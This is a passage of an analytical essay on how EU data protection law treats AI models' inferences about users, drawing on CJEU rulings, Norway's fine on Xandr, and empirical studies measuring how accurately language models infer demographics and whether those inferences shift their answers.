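The nurse gains little from this in practice. By the time she asks for a copy, the numbers usually no longer exist, and recital 64 of the GDPR discourages companies from keeping data only to answer such requests. Some services store part of the computation for minutes or hours so that they don't have to repeat it during a long conversation, but she could learn nothing from a list of unlabelled numbers. The duties that matter for such a short-lived guess are those that apply while it exists, such as fairness and not using it for an unrelated purpose.

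### Who can identify the user

All of this assumes that someone can identify her. The leading judgment on that condition is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The agency gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never had the key linking codes to names (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte.

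According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a personal opinion relates to its author by its nature, so a regulator doesn't also have to examine its purpose and effect. The Court also held that coded data remain personal data for an organisation that has the key, but may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. It assessed the duty to inform people from the controller's standpoint at the time of collection, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could identify the authors.

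According to Chiara, a recipient can treat the data as non-personal only if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, for instance because identification is illegal or impossible in practice. Burton, in *Rethinking Personal Data*, a practitioner's commentary, thinks this reasoning applies to all data, coded or not. If he is right, the same guess about a user can be personal data for one company and not for another.

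A chatbot with a logged-in account is the easy case, because any guess the model derives from a message can be traced to the account holder along with the message. The model may receive the text without a name, but in *Nowak* the Court considered it irrelevant whether the examiner knew whose script he was marking, since the examining body could find out. A contractor who reviews conversations without the account details might be in Deloitte's position, unless the conversations themselves reveal who the user is.

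Even if the user doesn't log in, the service receives her IP address. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that even a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of finding out who was using it. But if the operator has no realistic way to identify her, its guess about her is not personal data for that operator, even if the guess is that she has cancer. The GDPR gives her no rights over that guess, though it may skew the answer she gets just as much.

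When a model runs entirely on the user's own phone and sends nothing back, the developer never receives the guess. The GDPR exempts people's purely personal use of data, so the nurse doesn't become a controller by asking her phone about pensions. The developer may still be covered, because the Court held in its 2018 judgment on door-to-door preaching by Jehovah's Witnesses that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. A developer whose app guessed the user's income on the phone to pick advertisements would be deciding why and how the processing happens, and a regulator could reasonably call it a controller. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model is much less involved in what the model infers.

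### Indirect evidence of sensitive traits

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and certain genetic and biometric data. Age, sex and income are not on the list, so the guess in case 2 is ordinary personal data. "Anxious about money" probably is too, but a note that the nurse has an anxiety disorder would be health data.

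The Court of Justice has read the list broadly in three judgments. *OT* (case C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. Readers can usually infer a person's sexuality from their partner's name. The Court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data, because Article 9 covers data that reveal a trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

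In 2023, the Court ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), after Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining its users' Facebook accounts with data on their visits to other websites and apps. Those might include gay dating sites or the pages of political parties, and the Court held that linking such visits to an account can be processing of sensitive data. It also held that the ban on processing such data applies regardless of the company's aims and of whether the information revealed is correct. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the Court held, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

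In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the EU Court of Justice held that a customer's name, address and order for a non-prescription medicine are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. The case concerned a German pharmacist who sold such medicines through Amazon. The Court's Advocate General had advised that the orders were too uncertain an indication of anyone's health, since customers might be buying for a relative.

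After these judgments, a company can't defend itself by saying that it held no explicit statement, or that its inference was wrong or only a guess. The Court did not say how probable the inference has to be. All three cases involved a record that someone published, collected or stored, so they leave open whether a temporary calculation inside a model "reveals" anything.

### Norway's fine on Xandr

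A recent Norwegian decision applies this approach to advertising. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the case began in 2020 with a complaint from the Norwegian Consumer Council about Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr, an advertising technology company that Microsoft later bought, ran automatic auctions for the app's advertising space. When someone opened Grindr, their data could pass through Xandr to thousands of companies so advertisers could bid to show them an ad.

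On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian authority found that Xandr had processed at least people's advertising IDs, their IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. It classified these as data concerning sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on consent that Grindr had collected, but that consent was invalid. The authority held that each joint controller must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing. It found that Xandr had no legal basis under Article 6(1) and no exemption from the ban in Article 9(1).

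The fine was 92 million Norwegian kroner, the authority's highest so far, for conduct between July 2018 and April 2020. That is about €8.5 million according to the decision and €8.6 million according to the press release, as reported in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026). The authority also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about the processing while knowing it was under investigation. Xandr had three weeks from receiving the decision to appeal.

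The authority had already fined Grindr itself. Fortune (2021) reported that Grindr had argued, without success, that using the app did not reveal anyone's actual orientation because some users are straight or bi-curious. The same argument from uncertainty later failed in *Lindenapotheke*. In October 2025, the Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld a fine of 65 million kroner (MLex, *Grindr's Norwegian GDPR appeal fails as court upholds data disclosure fine*, 2025).

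In the Xandr case, the name of the app was enough to indicate that a user was gay, without a field labelled "gay". The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot built for people living with HIV, whose operator would be handling health data from the first login. It does not apply directly to ChatGPT, because using a general-purpose chatbot reveals nothing about a person's health or politics, though what they type into it may reveal a great deal.

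The decision also has some bearing on short-lived activations. According to *Norway fines Microsoft's Xandr NOK 92m over Grindr users' sensitive data* (Rijo, 2026), the authority described the auctions as happening in "a fraction of a second", and the GDPR still applied to them. But most of the harm came from sending readable data to other companies, so the case for applying the GDPR to an activation that stays on one server and then disappears is weaker.

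### If nearly every conversation is sensitive

People ask chatbots for halal recipes, for the side effects of a drug and for help with a letter to their union. If data are sensitive whenever somebody could infer a protected trait from them, most people's chat histories contain sensitive data, and the *Meta* ruling on mixed sets makes it difficult to treat the rest of a history as ordinary data. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Much of that information would not be sensitive under Article 9. But when they tried to infer traits from the histories of a smaller Indian group, voting preference was among the traits that the conversations exposed best.

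*The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) argued that with better analytics and broad legal definitions, everything might soon be or contain personal data, so data protection law would apply to everything. The consequences are more severe for sensitive data. A company can often process ordinary personal data on the basis of a contract or its legitimate interests, but neither lifts the ban in Article 9 on processing sensitive data. If a question about headaches counted as health data, the company would need explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions before answering it.

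After *Meta*, it is hard to avoid this result for text typed into a chatbot by arguing that data become sensitive only if the company intends to learn the trait. The Court expressly rejected a test based on aims, and such a test would also reward companies for not looking into what their systems infer. Some official guidance had pointed toward one. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance do not treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as health data in itself, but they do apply Article 9 when someone processes footage to deduce such traits.

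A test of actual use depends on whether the system treats the user differently because of the trait. A chatbot that answers a question about halal recipes has to process the word "halal", but it need not treat the user as a Muslim. If it leaves the wine out of a stew recipe a week later because it presumes she is Muslim, it has used the trait. This test suits language models well, and it covers the behaviour that people would object to. It fits the case law less well, since in *OT* it was enough that readers could deduce the trait, whether or not anyone did. It is also difficult to enforce, because an outsider who sees the recipe cannot tell why the wine was left out.

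The most promising reply is that whether data are sensitive depends on context, including how strongly they point to the trait, who will see them and what the company does with them. The name of a gay dating app points strongly to orientation, and an order for a particular medicine points fairly strongly to an illness, but a question about low-salt cooking could come from a heart patient, a heart patient's daughter or a caterer. The Court spoke of probability in *Lindenapotheke*, so there must be some level below which a hint is too weak to count. But nobody knows where that level is, and a company with millions of users can't check each message against it. Even on this reading, a company whose chatbot keeps long histories should assume that it holds sensitive data about many of its users, because hints that mean little separately add up.

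A draft of the European Commission's reform of digital laws, which leaked in 2025, would have solved the problem of trivial prompts by limiting sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a protected trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example that "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, while a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published on 19 November 2025. That is probably for the best, because the change would also have removed Article 9's protection when companies infer people's religion on purpose.

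### Politics without a label

Recommender systems raised the same question earlier. In *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compare several systems on the social network X. Its advertising tools offered explicit labels, which Dell, for example, used to exclude users who engaged with content labelled "#lesbian". Its fact-checking feature, Community Notes, estimates each user's ideology in order to select notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. As far as they know, the system that suggests accounts to follow was not designed to estimate ideology. Yet it represents each user as a list of numbers, in which they found a direction that matches users' political positions from left to right. They report that no combination of age, gender and other demographic variables could replace this direction.

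They also removed that direction, which made the recommendations more politically diverse without making them less relevant. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the system used the political information as well as encoding it. They conclude that such systems violate Article 9 if it is applied consistently, and that a company can no longer claim not to know once tools exist to find the direction. They extend the argument to chatbots, which infer traits from cues such as a name or a sport.

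The conclusion about X is plausible under both the use test and the Court's wording about indirect deduction. One could object that a company learns nobody's politics from an unlabelled direction it has never interpreted. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti needed ideology estimates for many users to interpret the direction, and they concede that a platform could hardly produce those estimates without itself breaching the GDPR. So a company might have to process sensitive data to find out whether it is already doing so. They suggest testing the system instead on politicians and parties whose positions are public. If that works, the objection is much weaker.

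The analogy with chatbots is only partial, because X's numbers describe a particular user over time, while a chatbot without memory computes its activations anew from its input text. A chatbot that keeps a lasting numerical summary of each user would be much closer to X, even if it stored no written description of them.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that classifying inferences as personal data does not protect people enough. In their view, the law controls the inputs to an analysis more than its outputs. Under *Nowak*, for example, a candidate can see the examiner's comments but has no general right to have the exam marked by a sound method. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions.

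Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. For instance, a bank that wanted to estimate the nurse's reliability from her spelling would have to explain why spelling is a fair way to judge a borrower, even if it predicted repayment.

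One objection is that the GDPR already covers part of this proposal, since it requires fair processing and accurate data. But a general duty of fairness doesn't oblige a company to set out its reasons beforehand, and a person rarely learns enough to complain afterwards. A more serious objection is that proving reliability takes data. To show that it guesses religion correctly, a company has to find out the religion of many people. An accurate guess can also do more harm than a wrong one, as it could for a gay man whose family doesn't know he is gay. The proposal addresses this last point, because its first two conditions concern whether an inference is acceptable, regardless of its accuracy. But "acceptable" is vague, and regulators would have to decide case by case which inferences society should tolerate, against opposition from companies that invoke trade secrets and the freedom to run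 a business.

The proposal would be a real improvement in case 5, where an estimate decides whether the nurse gets a service. It would do little about the unnoticed guess in case 2, because a company can't justify in advance an inference it doesn't know its model is making. The saved note in case 3 falls in between. It may not lead to any important decision, but somebody chose what the memory feature should record about people, and a regulator could ask them to defend that choice.

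## What models can infer about their users

Wachter and Mittelstadt would require companies to show that a high-risk inference is reliable, which means knowing how often it is correct. Researchers have measured this repeatedly for language models, with results ranging from near-human accuracy to slightly worse than always guessing the most common group. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to guess, so the results show what a model can infer on request, but not what it infers while answering a question about pensions or whether that inference changes the answer.

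### Long records

The best-known early result comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether nine language models could infer eight traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The models could infer traits that users had not stated. In one illustration, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, with its first guess right 85.5% of the time and one of its first three right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex and 86.2% for location, and was lowest for income, at 62.5%.

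These figures depend on how the researchers labeled the data. They took comments from 381 forums that were likely to reveal personal traits, read the profiles, and labeled the traits they could infer themselves, without asking the Reddit users. They then tested the models on the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. Eight traits for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so the test covers about a quarter of them. The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers on traits those readers could infer confidently. That is still impressive, because the readers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases, while the model had only the text. But it does not mean that GPT-4 could have inferred 85.5% of a random Reddit user's traits.

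Later systems collect far more than eight traits. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) split the work between four copies of a model: one plans, one fetches posts, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions. The Reddit users in their data had each written 857 posts and comments on average, and the system produced about 86 attributes per user. For example, one user's worry about fitting into a small sports car was a clue to his height. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. More than 98% of the attributes it produced had one of those ratings. Again, the judges were readers, so if a user had lied about his height, an inference based on the lie would have counted as correct.

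Zaman and Garimella had better evidence of the truth, since the 1,057 people whose ChatGPT histories they analysed had also filled in a survey. They removed messages in which users declared things like their age, gender or religion, and had the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B guess from the rest. They report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of people given a label who really belong to that group) with recall (the share of the group's members whom the model finds):

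F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged across groups, weighted by size, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, so the model did extract some information from the text. The country score may overstate the model's ability, though, because many Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese and the message filter targeted personal declarations, not place names.

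The errors were systematic. The model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. It also got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Its written reasons linked technical topics to men and Western countries, fluent English to Americans, and contemporary interests to young people. If the pattern holds in Europe, a 58-year-old nurse who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula could easily be classified as a younger man.

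The Indian participants' chat logs revealed even voting preference poorly, with a score of only 0.52, although they revealed it better than search and video histories did.

### A single question or conversation

With much less text, the results look quite different. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, took 212 questions that contain no demographic cues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked 18 models to reason about who had written them. For each of five attributes there were two possible values, such as male or female and urban or rural. The researchers counted how often a model named one of them instead of abstaining:

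response rate = questions with a definite guess / all questions

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Most models that guessed strongly favored the same profile of a male, white, urban, well-off and educated user. The cruise question was an exception on gender. A model attributed it to a woman, giving as its reason that women plan their travel in advance.

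DAIQ measures how willing models are to guess, not how accurate they are, because its questions have no right answer. Its instructions encouraged guessing, and models guessed substantially less when prompted to abstain if they lacked evidence. GPT-5 would not name a trait without a cue, but that doesn't show it would miss a real one.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately a model could infer users' traits from real conversations. They used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who had described themselves in a survey. They gave Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, one conversation at a time and told it to choose an option for each of seven traits. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly on controversial subjects. The table gives the percentage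 of correct answers.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always the commonest group | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Gender and English proficiency were the only traits on which Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group. It chose young, white, male and unmarried far too often, and it never placed a user in the group aged 55 and over. It scored 68.4% for ethnicity, but would have scored 73.2% by answering "white" every time. The researchers had switched off Kimi's reasoning mode to save computing costs, so a model that reasons before answering might do better. Even so, this test comes closest to what a chatbot has to work with when a new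 user asks it something.

### Why the results differ

Much of the gap comes from the amount of text. When Llama's final guess about a donated history was correct, the guess had typically settled within the first 5% of the history for gender and country, but only after 70% for age. The histories averaged roughly a thousand messages, so even 5% could be about fifty, whereas a PRISM conversation contains only a few.

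A longer conversation history helps a model learn about a user only if the extra text contains clues. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of simulated conversations that tests whether models pick up preferences a user has revealed only in passing. Adding or removing long stretches of coding and mathematics made no significant difference to how often OpenAI's models got a preference right.

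The task matters as much. A model that may answer "unknown" can avoid mistakes, but it finds fewer traits. Kimi's list of options did not include "unknown", and a model forced to guess from weak evidence tends to pick whatever group it treats as the default. Such guesses are tolerably accurate when the users resemble that group, but they were poor for the donated histories, where nobody was American.

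Studies also differ in whom they leave out. *SPARC* (2026), which extends this research to transcribed speech, lists the main ways of building such datasets. Staab and colleagues labelled profiles by hand. RedDust, which covers more than 300,000 Reddit users, takes its labels from phrases in which users disclose a trait. Both methods favour people who write about their own lives. A test on everybody, including people who only ask for help with Excel, should produce lower scores.

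Synthetic data can make the task even easier. When a language model writes messages as an elderly widow, it draws on its own associations with elderly widows, and another model trained on similar text may recognise them. A high score on synthetic users is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer the traits of real ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues contrast their weak results with earlier work in which models inferred traits accurately from synthetic conversations. Synthetic data can still be useful here, since the conclusions drawn from one public dataset, SynthPAI, were validated against real profiles.

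### What 90% accuracy means for one person

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, both for people who have a trait and for people who don't, and that 10% of a chatbot's users have the trait, say serious debts. Among 1,000 users, 100 have serious debts, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 900, which is another 90 people. It has flagged 180 people and is wrong about half of them. As a formula:

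P(debts | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The 10% is the base rate, the share of all users who have the trait. If half of the users had debts, 90% of the people the same classifier flagged would have them. If only 1% of users had debts, roughly 8% of the people flagged would. In the original example, the classifier has an overall accuracy of 90% because it classifies 900 of the 1,000 users correctly, but a program that answered "no debts" for everybody would be just as accurate.

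The same is true of real cues. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) found that news and social issues made up 48.7% of posts on X by users aged 65 and over, and 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. The topic is therefore a good clue to age. But suppose a service had ten young users for every old one, all posting equally often. For every 1,000 posts, young users would write 153 on these topics, while old users would write about 49 in their corresponding 100 posts, so about three out of four posts on these topics would still come from young people.

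The value of a flag that is right half the time depends on who uses it and for what. It would be useful to an advertiser selling debt counselling, because it raises the share of indebted people in the audience from 10% to 50%. But a user whom the chatbot treats as indebted has an even chance of not being in debt. If the chatbot only adds a sentence about cheaper options, a mistake hardly matters. If it leaves out every investment with any risk, 90 people get worse advice because of debts they do not have, with no explanation in the answer.

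Whether a guess is recorded as a probability or as a fact also affects its accuracy. An entry that gives a 50% likelihood of debt can be accurate for everyone it describes, like the heart patient's risk group in the Working Party's guidelines, while a note saying "in debt" is false for half of them. Unlike most classifiers, a chatbot can also ask the user. One question about savings and loans would sort the 180 people far better than the classifier did, and the trait would then be something they had stated rather than something the model had inferred.

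The example assumes equal accuracy for both groups, which is optimistic. Llama was much better at recognising men than women, so a single overall figure would have hidden the fact that most of the errors affected women.

### Right about the group or right about the person

Suppose a chatbot correctly guesses that a nurse dislikes financial risk. It might have inferred this from her age and sex, if women over fifty tend to invest cautiously, or from her messages, in which she described selling her shares each time the market fell. Accuracy tests don't distinguish between these cases, because the guess is correct in both.

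The difference shows when we compare the nurse with a colleague of the same age and sex who has happily traded volatile shares for years. A system that relies on the group average makes the same guess about both women. That guess is right for the nurse because she happens to be typical, but wrong for her colleague, no matter what the colleague has written. A system that relies on each woman's own history can tell them apart. A method can therefore score well on average while consistently failing people who are unusual for their group.

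PersonaMem-v2 offers a way to check whether models infer a user's preferences from evidence or from stereotypes. GPT-5 generated conversations for 1,000 invented people, with clues to their preferences placed in everyday tasks such as polishing an email. Some preferences fit a stereotype of the person, some contradict it and some are neutral. OpenAI's models picked the right response 48.9% of the time for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. Every conversation contained the evidence, so a model that relied only on the evidence should have done about equally well on all three. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on population averages than on individual behaviour. This is a reasonable reading, but GPT-5 also helped decide which preferences counted as stereotypical, so the gap partly measures agreement with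 GPT-5's idea of what is typical. The models did worst, at 17.5%, when they had to distinguish somebody else's preferences from the user's, so a chatbot asked for advice on a brother's behalf might mistake his preferences for the user's.

Another approach scores the grounds for a guess separately from its truth. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A separate model then classified each claim about the person as restating a fact, following from one by a single common-sense step, resting on a stereotype, or having no basis. Claims in the last two classes counted as over-inference even when they matched the person's hidden profile. Between 35% and 49% of claims were over-inferences, depending on the model. Most of these had no basis, and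 only about a quarter rested on stereotypes. The rate also varied by task, from 27% to 59%. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without making things up, so the higher rates reflect the task as much as the models.

Group averages probably matter most when a model knows little else about a user. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) created 48 artificial accounts on X, 27 of which escaped suspension, and had models with web access guess the owners' demographics. On these sparse accounts, the models relied on names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics, and their errors showed gender and political biases. Those biases largely vanished for 1,384 real people with more active accounts. The artificial sample is tiny, but the lack of other information is a plausible explanation for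 the biases, and a model also has little information about a user in a first conversation.

Interpreting a person's own history also takes a generalisation about a group, such as "people who sell when the market falls dislike risk", so it differs only in degree from guessing by age and sex. But a guess based on the nurse's history starts from something she did, and further evidence about her can overturn it, while nothing she explains will change her age or sex. If she says she sold the shares to pay for a new roof, the guess should change.

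A system that relies less on stereotypes and more on the nurse's own history may intrude on her more, because the company must keep and analyse more of that history. It can also be unclear from a short note which method produced it. In case 3, "anxious about money" could summarise three conversations in which the nurse worried about her mortgage, or it could be a guess based on her being a woman nearing retirement.

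## Whether inferred traits change the answers

A chatbot can guess a user's age correctly without using the guess, and it can give different advice because of a wrong guess. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about case 2, in which the nurse gets more cautious investment advice than somebody who writes like a young man. Testing whether that happens requires comparing her answer with the one she would have got if her message had given a different impression.

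### The matched-pair test

Researchers make this comparison by changing one detail of a conversation and leaving the rest alone. Because chatbots pick words partly at random, a single pair proves nothing. A proper test goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a question that should get the same answer whichever group the user belongs to.
2. Write two versions of the conversation that are identical except for a cue to the trait, such as a first name or a hobby.
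3. Collect many answers to each version, starting a fresh conversation every time.
4. Compare the two sets of answers as a whole.
5. Repeat with other cues to the same trait, and with no cue at all, to see which group's answers depart from the default.

Here is an invented example. Two nurses with the same experience have an offer to manage a hospital ward in Ghent, and each asks what starting salary to request. Their messages match word for word, except that one mentions knitting and the other mentions rugby. A researcher collects 200 answers for each. The knitter's answers average €61,200 and the rugby player's €62,000, so the difference is

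D = average(knitting) − average(rugby) = 61,200 − 62,000 = −800

Whether €800 is a lot depends on how much the answers vary anyway. If the standard deviation in each set is €2,000, the standard error of D, which measures how far D would typically stray through chance alone, is

√(2,000²/200 + 2,000²/200) = 200

D is four times the standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With only five answers per nurse, the standard error would be about €1,265, and a gap of the same size could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, the nurses could not detect it from their own answers. If the answers follow a bell curve and each nurse gets one, the knitter gets the lower figure about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the hobby had no effect.

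For yes-or-no questions, researchers can compare two percentages in the same way. Averages can match even when the answers differ, for instance if the model gives the knitter very low and very high figures that balance out, so comparing the spread of the figures is also useful.

### Changing only the name

Names are convenient cues because a researcher can swap Ashley for Brian without changing the question. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested six of OpenAI's models this way. The study generated new answers to 1.1 million prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024, as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. The models received the name through ChatGPT's memory or a line in the custom instructions. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

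Most of the answers were things like stories, code and letters, so there was no number to average. Instead, GPT-4o looked at pairs of answers without knowing which name had produced which, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. In one case the user wanted project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the name made no difference and both meanings were equally likely, a quarter of the pairs would still have teaching for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter would have the reverse. To cancel out this luck, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted one from the other:

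net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

For a choice between two kinds of answer, the net rate is the difference between two percentages. If the woman gets teaching projects with probability p and the man with probability q, the net rate is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. When the request was for "some" projects instead of "5", the names no longer made a difference.

In a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for requests to write a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, the model that Eloundou and colleagues studied most closely, ratings of accuracy, clarity and other qualities did not differ significantly between names. The results for race are less reliable than those for gender, because GPT-4o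 agreed less with human raters about racial stereotypes. The correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.86 for gender but 0.34 for Hispanic and white names.

Those models are old now, but OpenAI has kept a version of the test. It uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias on them. A score of zero would mean no difference between male and female names. GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, but two models released between them scored slightly lower than either, so there is no clear trend. OpenAI divides the raw score by ten to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. The result is therefore an estimate for ordinary use, and it isn't comparable with the 0.1% from 2024. The effect of a name is evidently small in these models, though only OpenAI has measured it on this scale.

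A name is also a weak cue compared with a whole conversation. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names doesn't capture any differences in how groups write or what they ask about. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for the public, also acknowledges that information other than names probably affects how fairly ChatGPT treats its users.

### Topic or trait

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used entire conversations as cues. They took real chats from PRISM, where the users' demographics are known, and added a question to the end of each. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered these questions, which covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each question was supposed to have an answer that did not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked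 this for the medical ones.

In some of these fields, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, although sex did not affect eligibility. The models were also less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries to them for the same job.

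The "more than half" figure counts every question with a detectable difference, however small, and with about 8,000 conversations even a very small difference is detectable. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues had also selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to show. The size of the effect is easy to judge only for salaries, where the largest average gap was just over $400.

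The title of their paper blames the way people talk, but people also talk about different things. There are at least two routes from a group to an answer:

group → way of writing → guessed trait → answer

group → topic → answer

If women in the dataset asked more about one subject and men about another, the model's answers to them could differ even if it inferred no one's gender. Kearney and colleagues did not try to separate this effect from that of inferred gender. Some participants may even have stated their identity outright.

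Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of the experiment in 2026 to separate them. They tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B) on 50 questions from each field, using real conversations from PRISM and a second dataset. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. On a salary of $60,000, $342 is about half of one per cent. In the other fields, the gap between the most distant groups was at most about two questions in 50. Individual conversations had far larger effects, moving the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The models always chose the most probable next token, so none of this variation came from random sampling.

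They then compared pairs of users, grouped by whether the two shared a topic and whether they belonged to the same group. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Moving from the same topic to different topics adds $194 to the difference if the users belong to the same group and $173 if they don't. Moving from the same group to different groups adds $25 if the topics match and $4 if they don't. Topic matters more than group here. But most of the difference remains even when both match, probably because the topic categories are so broad that two conversations on one topic can have little in common.

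Some of the topic effects make sense and others are hard to explain. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talking about a budget or a job search lowered it. Younger users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Users who chatted about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and people in Europe and the Americas chat about pets more. A conversation about abortion made Gemma's later legal answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

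Topic explains only part of the differences between groups. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topics to their statistical models, the influence of the demographic variables, which was already small, fell by about 15%. Style could account for some of what remained, as could details that the topic categories miss.

The comparison also has a blind spot, because a model might use the topic to guess the trait:

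topic → guessed trait → answer

If a model assumes everyone who mentions knitting is a woman, a man who knits gets the answer it would give a woman. In the table, this would look like an effect of the topic, since a man and a woman who both knit are treated alike. Neplenbroek and colleagues think demographic inference is unlikely to be the main mechanism, partly because models are bad at guessing traits from one conversation. That is some evidence, but a wrong guess can change an answer as easily as a right one. A better test would keep the mention of knitting and add a sentence in which the user states his sex. If the answer changed, the model had probably been guessing his sex; if it didn't, the topic itself would be the more likely cause.

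### Whether the law should care about the route

How a conversation changed an answer matters most under the influence reading, where the test for profiling is whether a predicted trait affected what the user got. When a chat about a dog leads to more cautious medical answers, the model doesn't seem to have predicted anything about the owner. But a model that recommends a higher salary after a conversation about five-star hotels may have treated the user as well off, and "economic situation" is listed in Article 4(4). Showing that an answer depended on the topic rather than the user's age or sex therefore doesn't settle whether the user was profiled, because a topic can be evidence of a personal aspect that isn't demographic.

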